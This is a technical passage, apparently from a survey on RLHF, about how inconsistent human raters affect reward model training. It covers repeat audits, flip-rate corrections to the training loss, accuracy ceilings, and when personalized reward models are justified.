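Adding more data of the same kind doesn't always help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set gave almost no improvement. But a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated the rest. This is good evidence that quality can matter more than volume, but the checking and selection changed several things at once, so the result can't show what a second label per pair would have contributed.

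*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why collecting many quick judgments may be inefficient. When raters pay little attention, the information in a label grows with the square of the attention they give it. Halving the attention per label then cuts the information to a quarter, so four times as many labels would be needed to compensate. If attention also varies between pairs, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores can rank responses in the wrong order. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't correct that, whether from new raters or existing ones.

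Other work on limited budgets focuses on which pairs to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this as the main design problem. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing informative pairs with little overlap gave better annotations on a tight budget. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having raters pick the best of a larger set of responses when human labels are scarce, and collecting more comparisons instead when AI judges make labels cheap.

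None of these studies compares the benefit of a second judgment by the same rater with that of a new rater or a new pair. The calculations in this section suggest that repeats would be the least useful of the three for training a reward model of average opinion. They add no new pair and no new person's taste, and the model can already average out a rater's slips over similar pairs.

### A small repeat audit in a large project

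A developer needs some repeats to measure how inconsistent its raters are, even if repeats are a poor way to improve the training data. A small random sample is enough. Suppose a project has 10,000 labels on two-option comparisons. The developer picks 5% of them at random and asks the original raters to repeat those 500 judgments, after a long enough gap that few will remember their answers. At $0.67 per judgment, this adds $335 to a bill of $6,700.

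If raters give the same answer on 75% of the repeats, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/500) = 0.019. The 95% interval is ±1.96 times that, so the audit measures self-agreement to within about 4 percentage points. The precision depends on the number of repeats and hardly at all on project size, so a project with 100,000 labels would also need about 500 repeats, or 0.5% of its labels.

Clustering by rater widens this margin. If each rater contributes m repeats, and two repeats by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the variance increases by a factor of

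1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 raters, 10 repeats each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. This multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.9, raising it from 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. Under the flip model, the wider margin corresponds to a flip rate between about 0.11 and 0.19.

Uneven workloads widen the margin. If five raters contributed 50 repeats each and 25 others contributed 10 each, the total would still be 500, but the margin would be about 7.5 points. Capping repeats per rater would narrow the margin, as long as the analysis gives the busiest raters' answers more weight to match their share of the labels.

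A correlation of 0.1 may be too high. It implies that raters' true self-agreement rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points, whereas the rates of the 16 crowd workers in the two-week experiment described earlier varied by only about 3 points. At that level, clustering would barely affect the margin. But those workers had passed strict screening, so a project with a more mixed pool should plan for the wider margin.

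The overall rate can hide large differences between groups. With 250 repeats each from experts and crowd workers, the margin of error on the difference between their self-agreement rates would be almost 8 percentage points, even without clustering. A developer who wants to correct each group's votes separately would need a larger audit.

For another $335, the developer could have a different rater judge each of the 500 items once. Suppose self-agreement is 75% and agreement between raters is 67%. The 8-point gap reflects lasting differences between raters. Because both rates come from the same items, the audit would measure the gap to within about 5 points, before allowing for clustering. That is precise enough to show that raters' settled views differ on average across the project, but not to show which items they differ on.

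## How can a measured flip rate be used in training and testing reward models?

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out human choices in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Raters' slips limit that accuracy, because no model can predict them. Developers can use a measured flip rate to find that limit and to correct the loss that the model minimizes in training.

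### The ceiling on accuracy

A model that always predicts the rater's primary choice matches every label except the flips, so its accuracy is 1 − f, where f is the flip rate. The repeated judgments of AI responses described earlier implied a flip rate of 0.20, which limits accuracy to 80%.

Raters in those data agreed with themselves only 68% of the time, but a reward model can match up to 80% of their labels. When a rater judges an item twice, each answer has a 20% chance of being a flip, so the two match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model's prediction doesn't flip, so when it is compared with a label, only the label can be a flip.

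If every judgment has the same flip rate, a self-agreement of s gives a ceiling of (1 + √(2s − 1))/2. The ceiling is lower if flip rates vary. For example, with a flip rate of 0.10 on half of the judgments and 0.36 on the other half, self-agreement is 68% and the ceiling is 77%, compared with 80% if the flip rate were uniform. The ceiling would fall to 68% only if raters were perfectly consistent on some judgments and chose at random on all the others. That extreme is unlikely, because many people in the kidney experiments leaned one way without being fully consistent.

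*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses participants' self-agreement as the benchmark for its reward model. The model matched 72.8% of 291 clear preferences, which the paper describes as "approaching" the 73.9% self-agreement on pairs where participants had called one response much better. But the formula gives a ceiling of about 85% for the model's agreement with the labels, so the model may have much more room to improve than the paper suggests. The 73.9% comes from only 46 repeats, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 74% to 93%. It could also be higher than the formula implies, because the tested labels were all strong preferences, while the repeats included weaker ones and ties.

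The flip rate also gives an estimate of how often the model predicts the primary choice. If it does so with probability a, and its errors are unrelated to the flips, its measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f,

so a = (m − f)/(1 − 2f). For an accuracy of 72.8% and a flip rate of 0.15, a is about 83%. Differences between models grow by the same factor. The model's lead of 5.8 points over a version without the memory features becomes about 8 points. In practice, models and raters probably both make more errors on close pairs, in which case 83% is too high.

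### When raters prefer different responses

A reward model's accuracy can also exceed the agreement between raters. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for AI-generated music and tested it on 500 pairs of clips. Three people judged the test pairs again and matched the original labels for musical quality 75.2% of the time, while the model matched them 78.2% of the time. For how well the music followed the instructions, people matched 75.0% of the labels and the model matched about 74%.

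The model's 3-point lead on musical quality could be due to chance, but a model can match raters' labels more often than raters match each other. If a share p of raters choose the more popular clip, a model that picks that clip matches a share p of the labels. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never higher than p. With 75.2% agreement, the highest possible accuracy for a model that gives everyone the same answer is between 75% and 85%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs.

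Combining several people's answers can likewise raise agreement above the rate between individual raters. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an OpenAI summarization dataset in which raters agreed 72% of the time. Taking the most common answer of three raters could raise agreement to 77%.

In the tablecloth example, the rates for the three populations are:

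| | Uniform | Divided | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater agreement | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Self-agreement | 52% | 100% | 58% |
| Accuracy of the best single answer for everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy of predicting each rater's primary choice | 60% | 100% | 70% |

In the mixed population, where 75% of raters prefer X and the flip rate is 0.3, a reward model that always chooses X matches 60% of the labels. A model can do better on such pairs, up to 70%, only if it has information about the rater.

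The votes alone are enough to calculate the 60%. The last row, which requires repeated judgments, shows the most a developer could gain by taking the rater into account.

### A loss that corrects for flips

In training, the usual loss for a recorded choice of X is L_X = −ln P(X over Y). For a recorded choice of Y, it is L_Y = −ln P(Y over X). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adjust this loss for a known flip rate. They developed the method for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it works for reward models too. When the recorded choice is X, the corrected loss is

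[(1 − f)L_X − f L_Y] / (1 − 2f).

The method gives extra weight to the loss for the recorded choice (L_X) and subtracts part of the loss for the opposite choice (L_Y). With a flip rate of 0.20, the corrected loss is (4/3)L_X − (1/3)L_Y.

To see why this works, suppose the rater's true preference is X. The recorded choice is X with probability 1 − f and Y with probability f, so the average corrected loss is

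{(1 − f)[(1 − f)L_X − f L_Y] + f[(1 − f)L_Y − f L_X]} / (1 − 2f).

The two L_Y terms cancel. The L_X terms add up to [(1 − f)² − f²]L_X = (1 − 2f)L_X. Dividing by 1 − 2f leaves L_X, the loss that a flip-free label would have given. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, so the effects of the flips average out over many labels.

If a pair has many votes, minimizing this loss is equivalent to training on the corrected share from the flip model, (p − f)/(1 − 2f). For the mixed population, the correction raises the share from 60% to 75% and the reward gap from 0.41 to 1.10.

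Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the opposite loss instead of subtracting it, giving (1 − f)L_X + f L_Y. This keeps a model from becoming overconfident about individual labels, but it moves the vote share further towards an even split. In the mixed population, the share falls from 60% to 54% and the gap from 0.41 to 0.16.

All of these methods still score X above Y. With enough data and a single flip rate for all raters, the correction changes the size of the gaps between scores but not which response scores higher. The size matters because later training magnifies the gaps. When groups of raters with different tastes have different flip rates, the correction can also change which response scores higher.

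Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that wrote positive movie reviews. They built 10,000 training comparisons with an automatic sentiment scorer and reversed 40% of the choices at random. With the corrected loss, the model's reviews scored 0.99 on average after 1,000 training steps, the same as with clean data. They scored 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. When the researchers trained a separate reward model first, the scores were 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with neither.

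This was a favourable test, because the researchers had made the flips themselves and knew the exact rate. The correction also can't restore the information lost to flips. According to their theory, at a flip rate of f it needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels as clean data would, which is 2.8 times as many at a rate of 0.20 and 6.3 times as many at 0.30.

When each pair has only one label, the corrected loss has no minimum, because L_X approaches zero but −f L_Y keeps falling as the gap in favour of the recorded choice grows. In practice, a flexible model could keep pushing the scores apart. Across many similar pairs, flipped labels counteract this, and the theory assumes that scores are bounded.

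The developer can also build the flips into the prediction by replacing P(X over Y) with (1 − f)P(X over Y) + f P(Y over X) before taking the logarithm. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased, since its average differs from the loss on clean labels. But with enough data, minimizing this loss gives the same scores as minimizing the corrected loss, and this loss can't fall below zero.

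### When the flip rate is wrong

Suppose the developer assumes a flip rate of e when the true rate is f. If the true preference is X, the average corrected loss becomes

[(1 − e − f)L_X + (f − e)L_Y] / (1 − 2e).

If e is too low, some of the opposite loss remains and the scores end up too close together. If e is too high, L_Y has a negative weight and the scores end up too far apart. For the mixed population, the results are:

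| Assumed flip rate | Corrected share for X | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 63% | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 0.30 (correct) | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.35 | 83% | 1.61 |
| 0.40 | 100% | No limit |

Overestimating the flip rate causes a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true rate is 0.30, an estimate of 0.20 corrects too little but still improves on the raw vote. An estimate of 0.40 corrects so much that no raters appear to prefer Y, when 25% actually do.

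A small audit may not be precise enough for lopsided pairs. The audit of 500 repeats in the previous section narrowed the flip rate only to between 0.11 and 0.19. For a pair with an 80% vote, the corrected gap would be 2.0 at a flip rate of 0.11 and 4.1 at 0.19, compared with 1.4 without correction. A developer who is unsure should therefore choose a flip rate towards the lower end of the range.

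Chowdhury and colleagues also used human comparisons collected by Anthropic, for which nobody knows the true flip rate. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and got the best accuracy on held-out labels with 0.1. With a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected loss then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. This suggests the method can help with human data, but a rate chosen for its accuracy isn't a measurement of how often raters flip.

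A flip rate can be measured precisely and still be wrong for correcting a reward model. In their correction, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that flips are added to the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model. If that randomness comes from raters who are nearly indifferent, as in the uniform population, a flip rate measured from repeated judgments includes their wavering too, and the correction turns a slight preference into an unlimited reward gap.

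### Noise rates inferred from disagreement between raters

Without repeats, a developer might estimate the flip rate from how often different raters disagree. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, a paper from Amazon and several universities, give formulas for this. If there are C equally common categories and errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, the error rate is

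(1 − 1/C)(1 − √κ),

where κ is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. For two categories, κ is 2A − 1, where A is inter-rater agreement. The result is the flip-rate formula with another rater's answer in place of the same rater's second answer.

The formula is sound if every item has one true answer, all raters have the same error rates, and one rater's errors on an item are unrelated to another's. Raters then share a primary choice on every item and can disagree only when someone makes an error.

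In the tablecloth example, raters share a preference only in the uniform population, but inter-rater agreement is 52% in all three populations, so κ is 0.04 and the estimated error rate is 0.40. That estimate is correct for the uniform population, but the true flip rate is 0 in the divided population and 0.30 in the mixed one. Correcting the 60% vote for X with a rate of 0.40 gives 100% for X in all three. The correction removes a minority of 40% in the divided population and 25% in the mixed one, although repeated judgments would clearly show both.

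Adding raters makes this worse. Bucarelli and colleagues combine the estimated error rate with all the labels on an item to calculate the probability that each possible answer is the true one. They prove that as the number of raters grows, the probability of one answer converges to 1. If 100 people voted 60 to 40 and the assumed error rate was 0.40, the calculated odds in favour of the majority answer would be about 3,300 to 1.

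The paper also describes a version that gives each rater separate error rates. It still assumes one true answer, so a rater who consistently holds a minority view would look error-prone.

The assumption is reasonable for some of the paper's tests. A classifier trained on the calculated probabilities was 74.1% accurate on photographs of ten kinds of objects, compared with 73.6% for one trained on majority votes. The difference was also small for the sentiment of English-language tweets by members of parliament (84.0% versus 83.3%). People may have lasting differences about sentiment, but Bucarelli and colleagues tested the classifiers against one label per tweet, which can't show whether the method suppresses a minority's view.

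Repeated judgments by the same rater provide a direct check on the flip rate. In the two-week experiment on offensive language described earlier, self-agreement implied a flip rate of 0.15, while inter-rater agreement would have implied 0.20. If 70% of raters call a text offensive, the corrected share is 79% with the first rate and 83% with the second. The error from using inter-rater agreement is modest here because most of the disagreement came from inconsistency, which a developer can't know in advance for a new task.

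### Strength labels as a stand-in for reliability

Many projects already record whether a rater finds one response slightly or much better. If strong preferences are more consistent, developers could give them more weight without collecting repeated judgments.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked a related idea in HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several raters record which response in each pair they prefer and how strongly, from 1 to 3. The researchers set aside one rater's judgment and, if the others all preferred the same response, averaged the strength of their preferences. They then checked whether the rater they had set aside also preferred that response.

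| Average strength of the other raters | Judgments set aside | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The 3.65-point difference between the weakest and strongest groups is statistically clear, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 4.3 points. But the audit measures agreement between raters, not each rater's consistency, because nobody judged a pair twice. Raters who all share a strong preference could still often change their answers on closer pairs.

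Agreement in these data is also unusually high. The counts imply that raters split on the direction in only about 118 of 2,467 pairs, or 5%. If two raters agreed 72% of the time, as in OpenAI's summarization data, three raters would split on 42% of pairs. Perfect agreement on 3,929 judgments could also result from how the dataset was prepared, for example if outlying judgments had already been dropped. The audit therefore provides little evidence about contested pairs, where a reliability weight would matter most.

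Strength labels alone had a small effect on training. The simplest method that Khorasani and colleagues tested requires a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. They used a reward model to compare responses from models trained this way with responses from ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. The method won 50.6% of the comparisons with a 1-billion-parameter model and 54.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Their best method won 65.3% with the larger model, but it also adjusted for response length and learned a separate scale for each prompt. They caution that this scale may reflect things other than rater noise.

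Of the repeated judgments discussed here, only the 75 in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* recorded preference strength. Self-agreement was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones. Taken at face value, these rates support giving slight preferences less weight but not discarding them. For votes near an even split, the information in a label is proportional to (1 − 2f)², which equals 2s − 1, where s is the self-agreement rate. This gives 0.48 for a strong preference and 0.17 for a slight one, so a slight preference carries about a third as much information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 291 of its 673 preferences for training and testing.

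### Removing contested pairs or inconsistent raters

Filtering by inter-rater agreement can remove useful pairs. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on a set of 2,000 pairs of summaries. One set had the highest agreement in the dataset, one had the lowest, one covered the full range of agreement and one was chosen at random. The model trained on the full range was the most accurate on a random test set, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was the least accurate.

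The best training set also depended on the quality being measured. The full-range model's scores correlated better than those of the model trained on high-agreement pairs with expert ratings of relevance (0.74 against 0.51) and coherence (0.54 against 0.35), but worse with ratings of factual consistency (0.35 against 0.75). Gooding and Mansoor suggest that maximizing agreement favours pairs with obvious differences, from which the model learns only superficial lessons. The four sets had the same number of pairs but not the same number of judgments, so the results don't show which set would be best for a given budget.

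Identifying inconsistent raters requires repeated judgments, and removing them helps only if they are very inconsistent. Suppose all raters have the same mix of tastes, but half have a flip rate of 0.05 and half have one of 0.30. The relative amounts of information in their labels are 0.81 and 0.16, so removing the less consistent half would discard 16% of the total. Keeping them would be slightly better even with an ordinary loss that weights all labels equally. If they were clicking at random, removing them would double the information that loss could use.

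Giving future work to consistent raters would be more useful than deleting old labels. In the first case, each new label from the consistent half would carry 67% more information than one from the original mix. But the developer has to identify those raters, and ten repeated judgments per rater are too few. With a cutoff of six matching answers out of ten, about 8% of raters with a true self-agreement of 75% would fail, and about 38% of those clicking at random would pass.

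A consistency filter would also keep a rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one, because that rater's self-agreement would be perfect. Reliability differed between demographic groups in the conjoint surveys described earlier, so a strict cutoff would remove more people from some groups than from others. Weighting and correcting the answers keeps every group in the data, though ordinary reliability weights still reduce the influence of less consistent groups.

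None of the studies in this section compares reward models trained with and without repeats using the same number of judgments. An experiment could give two teams 10,000 judgments each. One team would label 10,000 new pairs. The other would label 9,500 new pairs, use the remaining 500 judgments for repeats, and include the measured flip rates in the loss. Labeling 5% fewer pairs would raise the standard errors by only about 3%, so even a small benefit from the correction could make up for the lost pairs. Each test pair would need judgments from many raters, because flips in single labels would hide such a small difference.

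## When do repeated judgments justify learning separate preferences for separate people?

Correcting for flips still gives each response a single score, which can't suit everyone in a divided population. A developer could instead learn separate preferences for each person or type of person, but that helps only if people's differences last and carry over to responses they haven't seen.

### Two pairs that each split evenly

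Suppose a thousand people vote on the tablecloth pair and split 500 to 500. The same people also vote on two responses to a question about bread dough that won't rise. Again, one response lists the steps while the other also explains the chemistry, and the vote splits 500 to 500. The same 500 people may want the chemistry in both cases, or everyone who wants it for stains may prefer not to have it for bread.

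If each person judges only one pair, the two populations give identical data. If each person judges both pairs once, they look very different:

| | Same half | Opposite halves | Unrelated tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for the explained answer in each pair | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People who pick the same kind of answer in both, no flips | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| The same, with a flip rate of 0.20 | 68% | 32% | 50% |

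Revealing types of people therefore requires two linked judgments per person, but not repeated judgments of the same item. Repeats help explain why the linked judgments match, say, 68% of the time. People could have one general taste but flip their answers 20% of the time, in which case self-agreement would also be 68%. Or they could never flip, with 68% of them having the same taste in both cases, and self-agreement would be 100%. In the first population, asking a person more questions about stains would eventually show what they prefer for bread. In the second, even perfect knowledge of someone's taste in stain advice would predict their taste in bread advice only 68% of the time.

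### What anonymous comparisons leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In its example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units but loses 80% of comparisons.

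Bradley-Terry training provably ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating another one. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The guarantee doesn't hold when people have tastes that apply to many responses, such as a liking for long answers, because their departures are then not independent.

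Another of their theorems, however, covers the case where each comparison comes from a freshly drawn hidden context. Any algorithm that always gives the same output for the same data will then rank some population's average utilities wrongly, even with unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any continuous model of choice with at least two responses and two types of user.

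Shirali and colleagues also show that two linked answers per person are enough to approximately correct the training objective. The correction uses the variance between raters. To estimate it, they train a model to predict the probability that one person makes two particular choices, then apply it to the same pair of options twice. In the mixed population of the tablecloth example, a person chooses X both times with probability 0.39. Subtracting 0.6², the square of the average probability of choosing X, leaves the variance of 0.03 found earlier.

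The training data doesn't need to contain repeats, because the model extrapolates from different pairs. That saves money, but it assumes that a person's type is the only link between their answers. If someone hurries through a whole session, the model will treat the effects as part of their type.

Forced choices also hide people who have no preference and pick at random. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that repeated judgments identify lasting disagreement if each person's type stays fixed and their answers are otherwise independent. They also prove that only an option such as "neither" identifies the people without a preference. They suggest asking further questions or abstaining when many people choose that option, personalizing when lasting disagreement is high, and otherwise treating disagreement as noise.

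In the simulations, the threshold for personalizing is 0.15 on a scale where an even split between raters with firm preferences scores 1. The divided population scores 0.96. The mixed population scores only 0.12, so the rule would treat its disagreement as noise, although a quarter of its raters lean the other way. With 64 repeats of an item, the standard error in the mixed population would be about 0.12, as large as the score.

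### Three options instead of two

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and formality, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They show that one comparison per person does not reveal how the weights are distributed, even with infinitely many people. For example, if half of the population has certain weights and the other half has the opposite ones, people split 50 to 50 on every pair, whatever the weights are.

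One choice among three responses per person can be enough to distinguish disagreement between people from indifference. Suppose half of the population gives a long response a utility of 2, a medium one 0 and a short one −2, and the other half has the opposite preferences. People would split evenly between any two of the responses. When offered all three, about 44% would choose the long response, 44% the short one and 12% the medium one, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

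The theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, requires that the features vary freely around zero, that people's weights be unrelated to which responses they see, and that extreme weights be rare enough for the moments of the weight distribution to determine it. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for utilities that follow a joint normal distribution. We can learn how the utilities of different responses are correlated from people's choices of the best of three, but not from pairwise choices.

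Neither result removes the need for repeated judgments. If everyone wanted long answers on half of their days and short ones on the other half, the votes on three options would be the same as in the example. The distribution of tastes would be correct, but it would describe how tastes vary across days rather than across people. It also wouldn't show which taste a particular person has.

### How many answers per person?

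Linking answers to people matters even if a developer wants one model for everyone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. If people choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average utility from one comparison per person. More comparisons per person don't raise this limit for standard RLHF, which pools all the answers.

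In theory, a few repeats would solve the problem. Suppose 80% of people choose A over B with probability 0.6, and 20% choose it with probability 0.1. The vote is tied, but B has the higher average utility because the smaller group prefers it strongly. In the mirror-image population, 80% choose A with probability 0.4 and 20% with probability 0.9, so the vote is still tied but A has the higher average utility. Asking everyone twice doesn't distinguish the two populations, since 29% choose A both times in each. Asking three times does, because 17.3% choose A every time in the first population and 19.7% in the second.

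Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats per person and task needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between the systems being ranked. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, and no method can do fundamentally better. However, the number of people and tasks in their guarantee grows at least with 1/Δ², so halving Δ at least quadruples it. They assume that repeats are independent, utilities are bounded, and everyone has the same known Bradley-Terry scale, but they don't assume that people are similar.

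In one set of simulations, a method that randomly varied the number of repeats averaged only 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person and task. Real data often have fewer than that. Aiyer and Shao note that 240,000 votes on the Chatbot Arena website came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each, even before the votes are divided among tasks.

The shared scale is a strong assumption because it treats inconsistency as a sign of weak preference. If two people care equally about a response but one often clicks carelessly, the careless rater's preference will count for less.

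### Reward models for individuals

Training a separate reward model from scratch for each person would require far too many judgments per person. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes the standard alternative, in which everyone shares a set of learned features and each person has their own weights on them. Suppose one response is one unit more detailed and one unit more formal than another. Someone with a weight of 0.8 on detail and −0.3 on formality would score it 0.5 higher and choose it about 62% of the time. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) lets individual models differ in only a few directions, which should work best when people are similar.

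Other methods infer a rater's hidden type or profile. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) does so for new users from a limited number of questions. Chidambaram and colleagues train one language model per type and use all of a rater's choices to estimate which type they belong to. Suppose one type picks an explained answer over a short one 80% of the time, the other type does so 20% of the time, and both types are equally common. Each choice then changes the odds between the types by a factor of 4, so a rater who picks two explained answers and one short one has an 80% probability of belonging to the first type.

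With few judgments per person, noise makes people look more different than they are. If a person's weight on a feature is estimated from m comparisons where the two options differ by one unit of that feature and are chosen nearly equally often, its standard error is about 2/√m, which is 0.4 after 25 comparisons and 0.2 after 100. If the true weights have a variance of 0.25 across people, the weights estimated from 25 comparisons each would have a variance of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. A good method allows for this by moving each person's estimate towards the average, keeping only 0.25/0.41, or 61%, of the distance.

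More judgments help most when they cover different features. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the weights a person gives to features can be calculated exactly if the comparisons differ in as many independent ways as there are weights. But the calculation requires the person's probability of making each choice, which has to be estimated from repeated judgments or many similar comparisons, because a single answer isn't enough.

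### How much can a personal model gain?

Without repeats, a developer with the ratings from the earlier worked example would see only a combined 0.60 for the rater-by-item interaction and the residual, and might take all of it for personal taste. If leanings for or against length account for 0.16 of the interaction, as in another earlier example, the variance breaks down as follows:

| Source | Share of variance | What a personal model can do |
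|---|---|---|
| Response quality | 0.30 | Nothing extra, since a shared model can learn it |
| Severity | 0.10 | Predict scores better, but not choices |
| Leaning on length | 0.16 | Predict the person's view of new responses |
| Taste for single responses | 0.09 | Learn it only by asking about those responses |
| Residual | 0.35 | Nothing |

A model that ignored severity could explain at most 46% of the variance in ratings of new responses, compared with 30% for a shared model. The potential gain is 16 percentage points, about a quarter of the apparent 60.

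Experiments with simulated people show similarly modest gains. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 people from opinion polls in four countries, with 32 questions each. Their method predicted 74.2% of test choices, weighted by country size, compared with 73.9% for a single model. Separate models trained on each country's true labels reached only 74.8%, so there was little to gain. The simulation also removed any lasting differences between people in the same country, because it drew each person's answers from the country's overall percentages. If 84% of Mexicans supported a policy, each simulated Mexican had an 84% chance of supporting it.

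In another simulation, each person had one of three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice. Across the whole population, the single model was right 58.0% of the time. Sorting people into types from two-way choices gave the same accuracy, while sorting them from three-way choices gave 60.4%. Models trained on the true types reached 74.4%. In theory, one three-way choice per person was enough to identify the types, but in practice it produced only about a seventh of the improvement that came from knowing the true types.

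Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of rater with different tastes in length. A reward model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on matched the true average ranking on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. This method improved a single model shared by everyone, not personal models, and it required at least three labels per pair instead of one.

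Real people are harder to predict. In the kidney study described earlier, Keswani and colleagues found that models' error rates were 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and estimated priorities were both unstable than for people who were stable on both measures. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because changing answers to the same question lowers the highest accuracy a model can reach.

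### Testing on a later occasion

Developers often hold back some of each person's judgments to test the personal model. If all the judgments come from one session, the model can score higher by learning the person's mood that day. Suppose a shared model predicts 65% of choices on new pairs from the same session, and a personal model predicts 73%. When the same people judge more new pairs two weeks later, the shared model still predicts 65% but the personal model predicts only 69%, so half of the 8-point gain is gone.

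The later test should consist mainly of new pairs. On pairs that people have already judged, remembered answers and tastes specific to single responses would inflate the personal model's score without carrying over to new pairs. A few exact repeats are still useful for estimating the accuracy ceiling. It also helps to test each person's model on another person's judgments. If the gain remains, it probably came from better training in general rather than from knowledge of the first person.

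Such a test can be fairly precise without many judgments per person. If 100 people each judge 50 new pairs and the two models predict different winners on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points, before allowing for clustering by person. Dropout is a bigger problem, because people who return may have steadier tastes than people who don't.

### Is self-agreement the right divisor?

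Park and colleagues (2024) predicted survey answers for about 1,000 people and divided the predictions' accuracy by how consistently those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This adjusts for some answers being unpredictable, but it can make a prediction look better than it is.

Suppose the questions have two options, people repeat 82% of their answers, and predictions match 70% of them. The scaled score is 70/82, or 85%. Under the flip model, the flip rate is 0.10 and the ceiling on accuracy is 90%, so the predictions reach only 78% of that ceiling. Predicting everyone's primary choice perfectly would give a scaled score of 90/82, or 110%.

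Dividing accuracy by self-agreement is right for the narrower question of whether a prediction is as good a guide to someone's answer as their own answer from two weeks before. Even then, if the predictions are compared with the first set of answers, a real change of mind afterward lowers self-agreement but not accuracy, which raises the score. When people remember their first answers, self-agreement rises, which lowers the score.

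A scaled score also doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from information about individuals. If always guessing the most popular answer matched 65% of the answers in this example, it would get a scaled score of 79% without using any such information. The personal predictions would have gained 5 of the 25 points between that guess and the ceiling, or 20%.

### Lasting tastes, passing moods and misread questions

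The argument for personal models is strongest when a compromise suits hardly anyone. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each alternative, so standard training ranks it first, even though medium summaries have the lowest average utility. Separate models could give the first two types of reader the lengths they prefer.

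Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before personalizing anything. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' inconsistency, so a developer probably couldn't pick out the stable raters in advance. Their measure of inconsistency has the weaknesses described earlier, but the finding is a reason to measure stability directly.

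A judgment that reflects a passing mood isn't necessarily an error. Someone in a hurry wants a short answer that day. A profile that stored this preference would serve them badly on other days, whereas a setting or a direct request would work on any day. If tastes vary more within people than between them, letting users ask for what they want is probably better than predicting it.

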